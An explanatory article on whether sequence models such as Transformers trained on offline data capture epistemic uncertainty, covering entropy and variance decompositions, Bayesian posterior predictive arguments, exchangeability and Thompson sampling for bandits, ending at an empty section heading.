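# Do sequence models trained on offline data capture epistemic uncertainty? Theory and evidence from Transformers

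## What is epistemic uncertainty, and what does a sequence model output?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and it remains however much data anyone collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

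The distinction raises a problem for Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. A Transformer takes a sequence and outputs one probability for each thing that could come next. A probability of 50% could come from a coin toss or from a gap in knowledge, and the number alone doesn't show which. So researchers have asked whether the predictions of a Transformer trained only on recorded data carry any information about epistemic uncertainty and, if so, how to extract it.

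### One coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability α, called its bias. An observer sees the flips but not α, which makes α a latent variable. It stays fixed through a sequence of flips and differs from coin to coin. The observer's beliefs about α before any flip form the prior. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

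The observer updates those beliefs after each flip using Bayes' rule. To get the posterior, the observer multiplies the prior weight on each possible α by the probability of the flips so far under that α, then rescales the weights to add up to one. To predict the next flip, the observer averages α over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution. With a uniform prior and h heads in n flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For example, after seven heads in ten flips, it is 8/12, or about 67%.

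Averaging discards the spread of the beliefs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that an observer who finds every bias equally plausible and an observer who is certain the coin is fair both assign heads a probability of 1/2. Their predictions therefore have the same Shannon entropy, the usual measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Shannon entropy is the sum of −p log p over the possible outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 bit for any 50/50 prediction and 0 for a certain one.

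To separate the two observers one has to look behind the prediction at the beliefs about α. The most widely used method splits the entropy in two:

total entropy = average entropy left for someone who knows α + mutual information between α and the next flip

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it measures how much uncertainty about the next flip would disappear, on average, if the observer learned α. Four states of belief, all of which predict heads with probability 1/2, come out very differently:

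| Belief about the coin | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every bias equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same, after five heads in ten flips | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ten flips remove most of the epistemic uncertainty without changing the prediction. The aleatoric term also rises from 0.72 to 0.94, even though the coin has not changed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) explains that with finite data, the aleatoric term is only an estimate, based on current beliefs, of the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and this estimate can be far off.

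We can also describe the observer's ignorance without mentioning α. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) treats uncertainty as missing data. On this view, the observer lacks the rest of the coin's flips, and someone who had them all could count the heads.

### From flips to tokens and actions

A sequence model outputs a probability distribution over the next item, given the items before it. For text, the items are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive Transformer first turns each token in its context into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine information from earlier positions, using weights learned in training. The final layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. To generate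 text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes the probability of a complete response as the product of its next-token probabilities. A Transformer for coin flips needs only two tokens, so its output amounts to a single number, such as 0.67 for heads. That output has the form of a posterior predictive distribution but contains no explicit posterior over α.

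Training uses offline data, which is recorded in advance and which the model cannot add to by acting. At each position, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1% gives 6.6 bits. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many sequences. The weights then stay fixed, so any further adaptation to a task has to come from examples in the context, which is called in-context learning. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024) argue in *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* that the log loss by itself pushes the model's output towards the posterior predictive distribution.

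The tokens in this procedure need not be language. They can also represent actions, such as joystick moves, and the model predicts the next action in the same way as the next word piece. In offline reinforcement learning, the data are recorded episodes of some agent's behaviour, each a series of observations, actions and rewards. The Decision Transformer, from 2021, treats each episode as a sequence and predicts each action from the history and a target for future reward. Gato, a 2022 system from DeepMind, uses one trained network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

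The probabilities must be interpreted differently, however, because a recorded action reflects the choices of whoever collected the data. A 50% probability on "left" may mean only that the recorded players went left half the time. Dai and colleagues show that the learned action distribution is biased towards the data-collecting policy.

### What the model can be uncertain about

"The model's epistemic uncertainty" has at least three meanings in this literature, and results about one often do not apply to another.

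In one sense, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the latent task variable given the context. For the coin, this is uncertainty about α after the flips so far, and more flips in the context reduce it. Researchers usually study it by training small Transformers on artificial sequences, because they can then compute the correct Bayesian answer and compare it with the model's output. They also study it in agents that must identify a new game or find a goal. Some work examines it in large language models. For example, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's uncertainty into a part due to having too few examples in the prompt and a part due to noise in the task.

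Uncertainty about the network's weights is separate. A finite training set leaves many settings of the weights that fit about equally well but disagree on new inputs, and more training data would narrow them down. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give this as the standard Bayesian account, in which epistemic uncertainty is the posterior over the weights given the training data. Studies of this uncertainty train several networks, or sample approximate variations of one, and measure how much their predictions differ. A single Transformer has one setting of its weights, so there is no such disagreement to measure.

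Other papers treat uncertainty as doubt about whether an answer is correct. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty by whether a model knows enough to answer a given query. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the term "factual uncertainty" for doubt about whether generated content is true. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the model to estimate the probability that its answer is wrong. Studies of this type score a model's answers against an answer key and check whether the uncertain ones are wrong more often.

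A model can fit its training data well and still fail that test. If most of the training text repeats a popular misconception, a model that predicts the text perfectly will repeat the misconception with high confidence. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that a model's uncertainty and its accuracy are different quantities, and that only a comparison with something outside the model can connect them.

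Better training examples can reduce uncertainty about the weights, and better examples in the prompt can reduce uncertainty about the task. These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists both methods side by side as ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

An experiment by Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, shows how much this can matter. They trained a six-layer Transformer on arithmetic problems z = ax + by (mod p), with p fixed. The values of a and b differed between tasks, and the model had to infer them from examples in its context. They then sampled several sets of weights from an approximate posterior. They labelled the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions "aleatoric" and the disagreement between the networks "epistemic".

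These problems contain no randomness once a and b are fixed, so any uncertainty about z after seeing clean examples comes from a lack of knowledge. Yet as the number of examples grew from 1 to 32, the "aleatoric" term fell steadily, while the "epistemic" term rose at first and then dropped. Each sampled network probably can't determine a and b from only a few examples, so the average entropy, labeled "aleatoric", includes uncertainty about the task as well as any randomness in the data. The "epistemic" term measures disagreement between networks, which reflects uncertainty about the weights.

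### Exploring and abstaining

An agent that must make a single bet now needs only the predictive probability, wherever it comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often make this argument. It doesn't hold when the agent can wait, decline the bet or gather information.

Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. One has paid out on half of ten thousand plays, and nobody has ever tried the other. If the agent has a uniform prior, it gives each machine a 50% chance of paying out on the next play. With one play left, it doesn't matter which machine the agent chooses, but with a hundred left, it should try the new one, because it can stay if that machine pays out more often and switch back if it doesn't. Dai and colleagues note that efficient strategies for such problems depend on epistemic uncertainty. One such strategy, Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis from the posterior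 and acts as if it were true.

A language model that can decline to answer faces a comparable choice. *U-Space* (2026) observes that a wrong answer can be far worse than passing the question to an expert, and that models may present wrong conclusions fluently and authoritatively. The entropy of the output text is a poor guide to when a model should abstain, because a model that can answer correctly may still spread its probability over several correct phrasings (*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, 2025). Semantic entropy addresses this problem by grouping answers that share a meaning.

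Abstention is also a limited use of the information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, criticize most methods for estimating total uncertainty and using it only to accept or reject an answer. If a model could identify the source of its uncertainty, it could ask for clarification when the question was vague or look up a fact it lacked.

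### Is the split well defined?

Even for coins, the boundary between randomness and ignorance depends on the setup. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a coin in flight could predict the landing better than chance, so what had counted as randomness would be ignorance. For language models, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the two categories insufficient on their own, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls them too crude.

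*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions of uncertainty. Its clearest example is the coin that must be either two-headed or two-tailed. Epistemic uncertainty about this coin is the maximum possible if it is defined as disagreement between hypotheses, as in the table above, but close to zero if it is defined by how many hypotheses remain, since only two are left. Chatbots complicate the definitions further because they can ask questions. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible for a system that must answer immediately but reducible for one that can ask which country the user means.

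Nguyen-Hien and colleagues respond by defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an available experiment can reduce, not only uncertainty about the model's parameters. They count a clarifying question, a new prompt template or a different set of examples as experiments. If C is the extra context, the reducible part is the entropy of the answer without C minus its average entropy with C. Hou and colleagues, in 2024, measured how much clarifying a question reduces uncertainty and called that quantity aleatoric, although they recommended that the system reduce it by asking the user. Under Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition, it would be epistemic. They acknowledge that their approach requires someone to name the possible sources of uncertainty in advance and have a way to vary them.

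*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a proof that supports making the definition relative in this way. Its construction can be translated into coins. Coin A is fair, and coin B is either two-headed or two-tailed. Every training record is a flip of A, and the question is how B will land. The mutual information is one bit, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure. But more flips of A don't reduce it, so none of it is epistemic by the standard definition, "removable by more training data". A single flip of B would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind removes and a part that only data from a different source removes.

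This matters in offline training because a model that learns from existing records cannot flip coin B itself. If B appears in only one record in a thousand, the model needs on the order of a thousand records before it can learn much about B.

The terms can still be useful despite these objections, which show that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which hypotheses are considered and which further data count. An experimenter who trains a small Transformer on coin flips can specify both, but in an open-ended conversation usually nobody has. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms, particularly for choosing training data, provided that authors state what they mean by them and what they will use the estimate for.

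## Why would next-step prediction teach a model to express uncertainty?

Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random, flips it several times, writes down the results and puts it back, then repeats this a million times. The records don't include which kind of coin was flipped. A Transformer then learns to predict each flip from the earlier flips in the same record.

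The predictions that minimise the log loss are those of a Bayesian observer who knows the mix of coins in the bag but not which one was drawn. The observer's uncertainty about the coin affects these predictions, so a model that matches them has to reflect that uncertainty, even though it is not an explicit part of this procedure.

### Three heads in a row

Suppose the first three flips are heads. A fair coin does this with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and a biased one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The two kinds are equally common, so the posterior probability that this coin is biased is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125) = 0.854. To predict the fourth flip, the observer averages the two chances of heads, 0.9 and 0.5, weighted by the posterior, and gets 0.841.

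A program that only counts gets the same answer. It can find every record that begins "HHH" and report how often heads comes next, without representing the coins or their biases. Of the million records, about 427,000 begin with three heads, 364,500 from biased coins and 62,500 from fair ones. Heads comes next in about 328,050 of the first group and 31,250 of the second, or 359,300 in all, and 359,300/427,000 is 0.841.

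The two methods agree because selecting records by how they begin has the same effect as Bayes' rule. Biased coins make up half the bag but 85.4% of the records that begin with three heads. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such data as "Bayes-filtered". Longer records work the same way:

| Flips so far | Probability that the coin is biased | Predicted chance of heads |
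| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| H | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| HH | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| HHH | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| HHHT | 0.538 | 0.715 |
| HHHTT | 0.189 | 0.576 |

### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Dai and colleagues state the general result for supervised training on offline data. In their set-up, each sequence has its own latent task variable θ, drawn from a prior p(θ). Outcomes appear one at a time, with probabilities that depend on θ and possibly on earlier outcomes. Let h be the history so far and y the next outcome.

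Many values of θ could have produced the same history. Among all the sequences that begin with h, each value occurs in proportion to its posterior probability p(θ | h). The distribution of the next outcome across those sequences is therefore

p(y | h) = ∫ p(y | h, θ) p(θ | h) dθ

which is the posterior predictive distribution. For the bag of coins, the integral is a sum of two terms.

Now let q(y | h) be the model's prediction. Its expected log loss after h is −Σ p(y | h) log q(y | h), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Adding and subtracting log p(y | h) splits this into two parts:

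expected log loss after h = −Σ p(y | h) log p(y | h) + Σ p(y | h) log [p(y | h)/q(y | h)]

The first part is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. It doesn't depend on q, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the extra loss from predicting with q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q/p and averaging over p gives Σ p log(q/p) ≤ 0, and the KL divergence is minus that sum.

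Training adds up the loss over positions and averages it over the histories in the data. The total is

expected loss = constant + the sum over positions of the average KL divergence between p(y | h) and q(y | h)

The histories come from the records, so the model cannot lower its loss by steering towards easier ones. The loss reaches its minimum only if q matches the posterior predictive distribution after every history that can occur. The variable θ does not appear in the loss. Ortega and colleagues write that the training objective "implicitly marginalizes" over θ, meaning that sampling many sequences replaces computing the integral over θ.

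For the coins, we can calculate the average loss on the fourth flip after three heads:

| Predicted chance of heads | Average loss (bits) | What the prediction ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.841 | 0.631 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.655 | The chance that the coin is fair |
| 0.7 | 0.708 | The three flips |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | The flips and the biased coins |

A model that predicts 0.9 has identified the more likely kind of coin but leaves no probability for the other kind. The log loss penalises this overconfidence by only 0.024 bits, so a model can have a nearly optimal loss and still fail to account for most of the uncertainty about the task.

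The loss should also fall as a record gets longer. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies the derivation at each position to find the lowest possible loss there. In the coin example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.881 bits on the first flip and 0.820 on the fourth. With more flips it approaches 0.734, the average loss of someone who knows which kind of coin is in use. The excess over 0.734 is the average mutual information between the next flip and the kind of coin, which is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. It falls from 0.147 bits on the first flip to 0.085 on the fourth. When Riechers and colleagues trained Transformers on several simple artificial processes, the loss at each position converged to the calculated minimum.

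Dai and colleagues conclude that a well-trained sequence model's predictions contain epistemic uncertainty, because the posterior predictive distribution depends on p(θ | h). A single probability still mixes this uncertainty with randomness, so Fortini, Petrone and colleagues describe the output of such a network as its total predictive uncertainty in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026).

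Dai and colleagues also note that the predictions reflect uncertainty about θ, which differs between sequences, but not about hyperparameters, which describe how θ varies. In the coin example, the share of biased coins in the bag is a hyperparameter. A model trained on a small set of records might get that share wrong, and nothing in its output would indicate the possible error.

### When the input is itself a clue

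Many datasets pair each outcome with an input, such as a diagnosis with a patient's test results. Dai and colleagues assume that the inputs alone carry no information about θ, so in their formula the posterior over θ depends on past inputs and outcomes but not on the current input.

According to *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp et al., 2026), that assumption often fails. Suppose the records note which hand threw each coin, and the people with biased coins are mostly left-handed. A left-handed throw is then evidence of a biased coin even before the coin lands, and the prediction with the lowest log loss uses this evidence.

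Kobialka and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which they could calculate the correct prediction with and without the clue from the current input. After ordinary training, a Transformer's predictions followed the version that used the clue. They also proved that the difference between the two versions disappears for typical inputs as the context grows, provided the posterior settles on a single task. The central result still holds, but its posterior must be conditioned on everything the model has seen, including the current input.

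### Where the result comes from

Kuboki (1990), in *An interpretation of a candidate's formula*, credits Aitchison (1975) with observing that the Bayesian predictive distribution has the lowest expected KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the prior. Aitchison also compared it with the common practice of estimating a parameter and then predicting as if the estimate were exact. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) recounts that, given a prior, any such prediction does worse on average. The prediction of 0.9 after three heads is an example.

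Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to neural networks with memory. They studied meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The procedure repeatedly draws a task, generates a sequence from it and trains the network to predict that sequence. On a new sequence, the trained network behaves as if it were performing Bayesian updates, although nobody programmed it to.

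They also cite a bound on how much not knowing the task θ can increase the loss. Over a whole sequence, the ideal Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor given θ by at most −log p(θ). Each kind of coin in the bag has a prior probability of 1/2, so not knowing the kind of coin adds at most 1 bit to the total loss, even over a million flips.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the result into a practical method, the prior-fitted network. They train a Transformer to predict hidden labels in many synthetic datasets. Given a real dataset, the trained network outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. Conventional methods usually approximate the posterior first and then average over it, which can be slow. A prior-fitted network skips both steps, and its designers need only a program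 that generates datasets from their chosen prior.

The designers of a language model don't choose a prior in this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats the latent variable as a "concept" that shapes a whole document, such as the usual format of a short biography. A model that can infer the concept from the start of a document will predict the rest better. The same ability could explain how a model learns from examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers that the text pairs names with nationalities, so it continues with "Polish".

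The prompt in this example doesn't resemble an ordinary biography, which would continue with Einstein's occupation rather than move on to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still find the right concept if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the unusual format. Its most likely answer then becomes the best available one as the number of examples grows. The theorem does not guarantee that the model gives that answer the right probability, so it supports claims about accuracy more than claims about uncertainty.

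Dai and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that training on offline data can support exploration. They reweight the loss to remove the bias towards the policy that collected the data.

### The conditions

The derivation describes the best possible predictor. A trained Transformer comes close to it only with enough data, enough capacity and successful optimisation. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

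Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work out how data and capacity interact. They study a simplified Transformer that gives every example in the context equal weight, and they measure error by squared loss. The error has two components. One is the remaining uncertainty about the task, which even the ideal Bayesian predictor faces and which only a longer context can reduce. The other is the gap between the trained model and that ideal predictor. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the gap is proportional to

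m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where N is the number of training sequences, p is their length and m is the number of features the network learns. The constants α and d describe the smoothness and dimension of the problem. A larger m reduces the first term but increases the second, so a bigger network needs more data to benefit fully from its size.

Capacity also depends on the number of layers. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs weights by hand for Gaussian process regression, a standard method of fitting curves to noisy points. Each layer performs one step of an iterative calculation of the predictive mean and variance, and the error in both shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. This proves that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption"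 that training reaches the minimum of the loss.

A model whose loss is close to the minimum must be close to the posterior predictive distribution on average, because the excess loss is the average KL divergence between the two. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* extends this to long continuations, showing that if the offline log loss is nearly optimal, sequences the model generates are hard to distinguish from true posterior samples.

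However, the average loss can be low even if the model makes large errors after rare histories. Only about one record in 2,000 from the bag begins with ten tails, so a bad prediction after ten tails barely changes the loss. The loss doesn't constrain predictions after histories that never occur.

The model's predictions could be wrong for a new bag even when the histories look familiar. If only 10% of the new bag's coins were biased, the correct prediction after three heads would be 0.657, but the trained model would still give 0.841. It would be applying Bayes' rule correctly with the wrong prior. Language models may often have a similar problem, since prompts can differ from the training text. In small-scale experiments by Xie and colleagues, training loss alone did not determine how well a model handled prompts, since larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller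 ones with the same loss.

### Predictions without a stored posterior

All of this concerns which prediction should follow which history. It does not show that the network stores a posterior anywhere. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that the proof doesn't depend on the network being a Transformer. They also stress that they make no claim about a posterior over the network's weights.

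The counting program gives the right answer after three heads without calculating the probability that the coin is biased. It stores one frequency for each possible beginning, which becomes impractical for long records because thirty flips can come out in more than a billion ways. A network could instead keep only the number of heads and tails, which is all the information needed to predict the next flip. It could then convert those two counts directly into a prediction, still without calculating that probability.

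Researchers therefore have to look inside trained networks to see what they compute. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory, on flips of coins with unknown bias. When they plotted its memory states, they saw a grid much like the one a program counting heads and tails would produce. But the training objective does not require this arrangement, and Ortega and colleagues note that different training runs can produce different internal states. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents more broadly and found close similarities in both behaviour and internal representations.

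Nagler (2023) argues in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that even the behaviour of prior-fitted networks does not require a Bayesian explanation. Nagler describes them as "pre-tuned, but untrained predictors", meaning that pretraining selects a good general procedure for turning a dataset into predictions, and says that conventional statistics can explain why the procedure works. This account is compatible with the Bayesian one, since a procedure can produce Bayesian predictions without using explicit beliefs.

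The function as a whole can still carry more information than any single prediction. Riechers and colleagues note that two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions later on. Suppose some records begin with a label showing that the coin is fair, and others with a label showing that it is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. The correct prediction for heads on the first flip is 50% in both cases. After one head, it stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 100% for the second coin. A model that minimises the loss at every position must get both predictions right, so its uncertainty about the second coin is reflected in how far its prediction moves after one flip.

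## Can ignorance be separated from noise in the model's predictions?

Even a perfect one-step prediction cannot separate ignorance from noise, because a coin whose bias is unknown and a coin known to be close to fair can have the same predicted chance of heads. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias α, the prediction is 1/2 both before any flip and after 50 heads and 50 tails, but the variance of the posterior over α falls from 0.083 to 0.0024.

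Fortini and colleagues connect these numbers to the prediction through the law of total variance. If Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then

variance of Y = posterior average of α(1 − α) + posterior variance of α

As in the entropy split, the first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Their sum equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of heads, so every coin with the same prediction has the same total:

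| Belief about the coin | p | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Chance of heads after one more head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every bias equally plausible | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.667 |
| The same, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.0024 | 0.505 |
| Certainly fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always lands on one unknown side | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

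The last column contains what the single prediction leaves out. Call its value p′. Flips are independent once α is known, so the probability of two heads in a row is the posterior average of α². A correct sequence model gives the same event the probability p × p′. Subtracting p² leaves the variance of α:

epistemic variance = p(p′ − p)

For the uniform prior, this is 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5), or 0.083. One can therefore get the answer from a model that has learned to predict coin flips perfectly, but only by querying it twice, the second time with an imagined flip in the context.

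### Generating the rest of the sequence

Two queries give the variance of α but not the shape of its posterior, and in many tasks the hidden variable is more complicated than a single number. Longer continuations recover the full posterior, for a reason that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items, so the coin-flip sequences HHT, HTH and THH are equally likely. De Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, states that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a hidden parameter and then drawing every outcome independently given that parameter. For coin flips, the parameter is the long-run share of heads.

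*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to Transformers. The model takes the flips so far and generates a long continuation. If its predictions are correct, the continuation is a sample from the joint distribution of future flips. By de Finetti's theorem, sampling from this distribution is the same as drawing α from the posterior and then repeatedly flipping a coin with that bias. The share of heads in the continuation settles at the drawn α, so each continuation yields one sample from the posterior.

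With a uniform prior and no observed flips, the model gives the first imagined flip a 1/2 chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the next has a 2/3 chance, and after another head the chance is 3/4. Early imagined flips strongly affect later predictions, so the share of heads varies widely between runs. After 1,000 imagined flips, every count of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. After 50 real heads and 50 real tails, an imagined head moves the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.505, and about 95% of long continuations end with between 40% and 60% heads.

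Mittal and colleagues also work through an example with normal distributions. Each outcome is an unknown mean θ plus noise of variance τ², and after t observations the posterior over θ has variance σ_t². The one-step prediction has variance σ_t² + τ², so a total of 4 could be 3 from ignorance and 1 from noise, or 1 from ignorance and 3 from noise. The noise averages out over a long continuation, so the variance of the average across continuations approaches σ_t².

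They prove that treating future outcomes as separate one-step predictions loses exactly the information that those outcomes carry about one another. If a coin always lands on the same unknown side, the correct joint distribution gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/2. Ten separate 50% predictions give it 1/1,024, which adds 9 bits of log loss. For a coin known to be fair, both methods give 1/1,024, so no information is lost.

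In experiments, the same trained Transformers did much better with multi-step generation than with one-step prediction. On a problem with two slot machines and 100 plays, Thompson sampling with multi-step generation had up to 60% less regret, meaning reward lost by not always playing the better machine. When the model chose which data points to have labelled, multi-step generation reached the same accuracy with almost ten times fewer labels. One-step predictions steered the model towards points that were merely noisy.

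### Does the network have to ignore order?

De Finetti's theorem requires exchangeability, which an ordinary Transformer doesn't guarantee. Several groups have tried to build it in through the attention mask, which determines what each position in the context can attend to. Language models use a causal mask, which limits each position to earlier ones. Prior-fitted networks let all the examples in the context attend to one another, so shuffling them doesn't change the next prediction.

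Mittal and colleagues show that a model's predictions can be unaffected by the order of its context without the model being consistent with Bayesian inference. In a coin-flip version of their counterexample, a model always gives heads a 2/3 chance on the first two flips, then gives tails on the third a probability equal to the share of heads so far. Swapping the first two flips doesn't change the third prediction. But heads has a 2/3 chance on the first flip and, on average, only a 1/3 chance on the third, so the order of a sequence changes its probability. The model also violates the martingale property, which requires its prediction to stay the same on average as its own samples are added to the context, and a continuation from it need not represent a posterior sample of anything.

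The special masks did not help in practice either. On artificial curve-fitting data, the two designs performed about equally on sequences no longer than those in training. The causal mask did about 10% better on longer sequences and needed up to 20% less training. It also takes less computation to generate long sequences, because the network can reuse its earlier calculations. With the other mask, each new outcome changes the information available to all the previous positions, so the network must redo those calculations.

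### Using imagined outcomes to choose actions

In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues make weaker assumptions. They assume that the real outcomes are exchangeable, but they don't require the model to be, as long as it predicts well.

They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the outcome of the one it picked. Imagine a table with a row for each action and a column for each round, where each cell holds the outcome that action would have in that round. Someone with the full table could average each row and pick the best. The agent's uncertainty consists of the empty cells, and its method, Thompson sampling via autoregressive generation, fills them in:

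1. Copy the outcomes observed so far into the table.
2. Sample the missing outcomes of each action one at a time, each conditioned on the real outcomes and on those already sampled.
3. Take the action with the highest row average.
4. Record the real outcome, discard the imagined ones and start again.

If the sequence model is exact, the completed table is a sample from the posterior, and so is the identity of its best row. The agent therefore picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best, which defines Thompson sampling. The agent sometimes picks an action with few observations because that action's imagined average varies widely between samples, but it almost never picks one with a long, poor record.

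A trained model is only approximately right, and an agent that acts on its own mistakes might never collect the data to correct them. Cai and colleagues bound the damage. With A actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1,

average regret per round ≤ √(A log A / 2T) + √(A/2 × excess loss)

The first term is the reward ordinarily lost to exploring, and it shrinks as play continues. The excess loss is the gap between the model's log loss on offline data and the lowest possible loss, summed over a full sequence of T outcomes for one action. Unlike most guarantees in reinforcement learning, this one doesn't require the offline data to resemble what the agent will encounter once it acts. This is because the log loss over a whole sequence already measures errors in the joint distribution and, by exchangeability, it doesn't matter in which rounds the agent observed an action.

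However, even a small excess loss can weaken the bound considerably. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, exploration accounts for at most 0.11 per round. An excess loss of 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over an entire sequence can add as much as 0.07, and more rounds don't reduce it. Cai and colleagues give an example where this lasting penalty occurs. If the model puts an action's chance of being best below 1/T, the action is played less than once on average over T rounds, and if that estimate is wrong, no data arrives to correct it. Like the guarantee for predictions, the bound holds only on average over tasks from the training distribution.

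The main experiment used click records for about 11,000 articles from Microsoft's MIND news dataset. A small language model processed each headline, and the sequence model learned to predict clicks from the headline and earlier clicks. For 2,280 articles held out of training, Cai and colleagues simulated click sequences before any reader had clicked and used their spread to build intervals for each article's click rate. The intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should have.

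An ensemble of 50 neural networks, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, did extremely badly on the same test. Cai and colleagues think this is because the networks estimate the average click rate of articles with a given headline. The networks can agree closely on that average even when a particular article's click rate is far from it. The test depended on uncertainty about the particular article rather than about the networks' weights.

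Good intervals improved decisions only modestly. When the agent had to choose among ten articles, the versions that read headlines had the lowest regret, but the regret of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior and no headlines was not much higher. Cai and colleagues suggest that this dataset understates the value of text.

To save computation, the model in the experiments generated only 500 outcomes per action instead of all the missing ones, with little effect on regret. Stopping early leaves some noise in the average, which matters more as real data accumulates. For the coin with 50 heads and 50 tails, the average of 500 imagined flips has a variance of 0.0029, compared with a true epistemic variance of 0.0024.

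### Two shortcuts that fail

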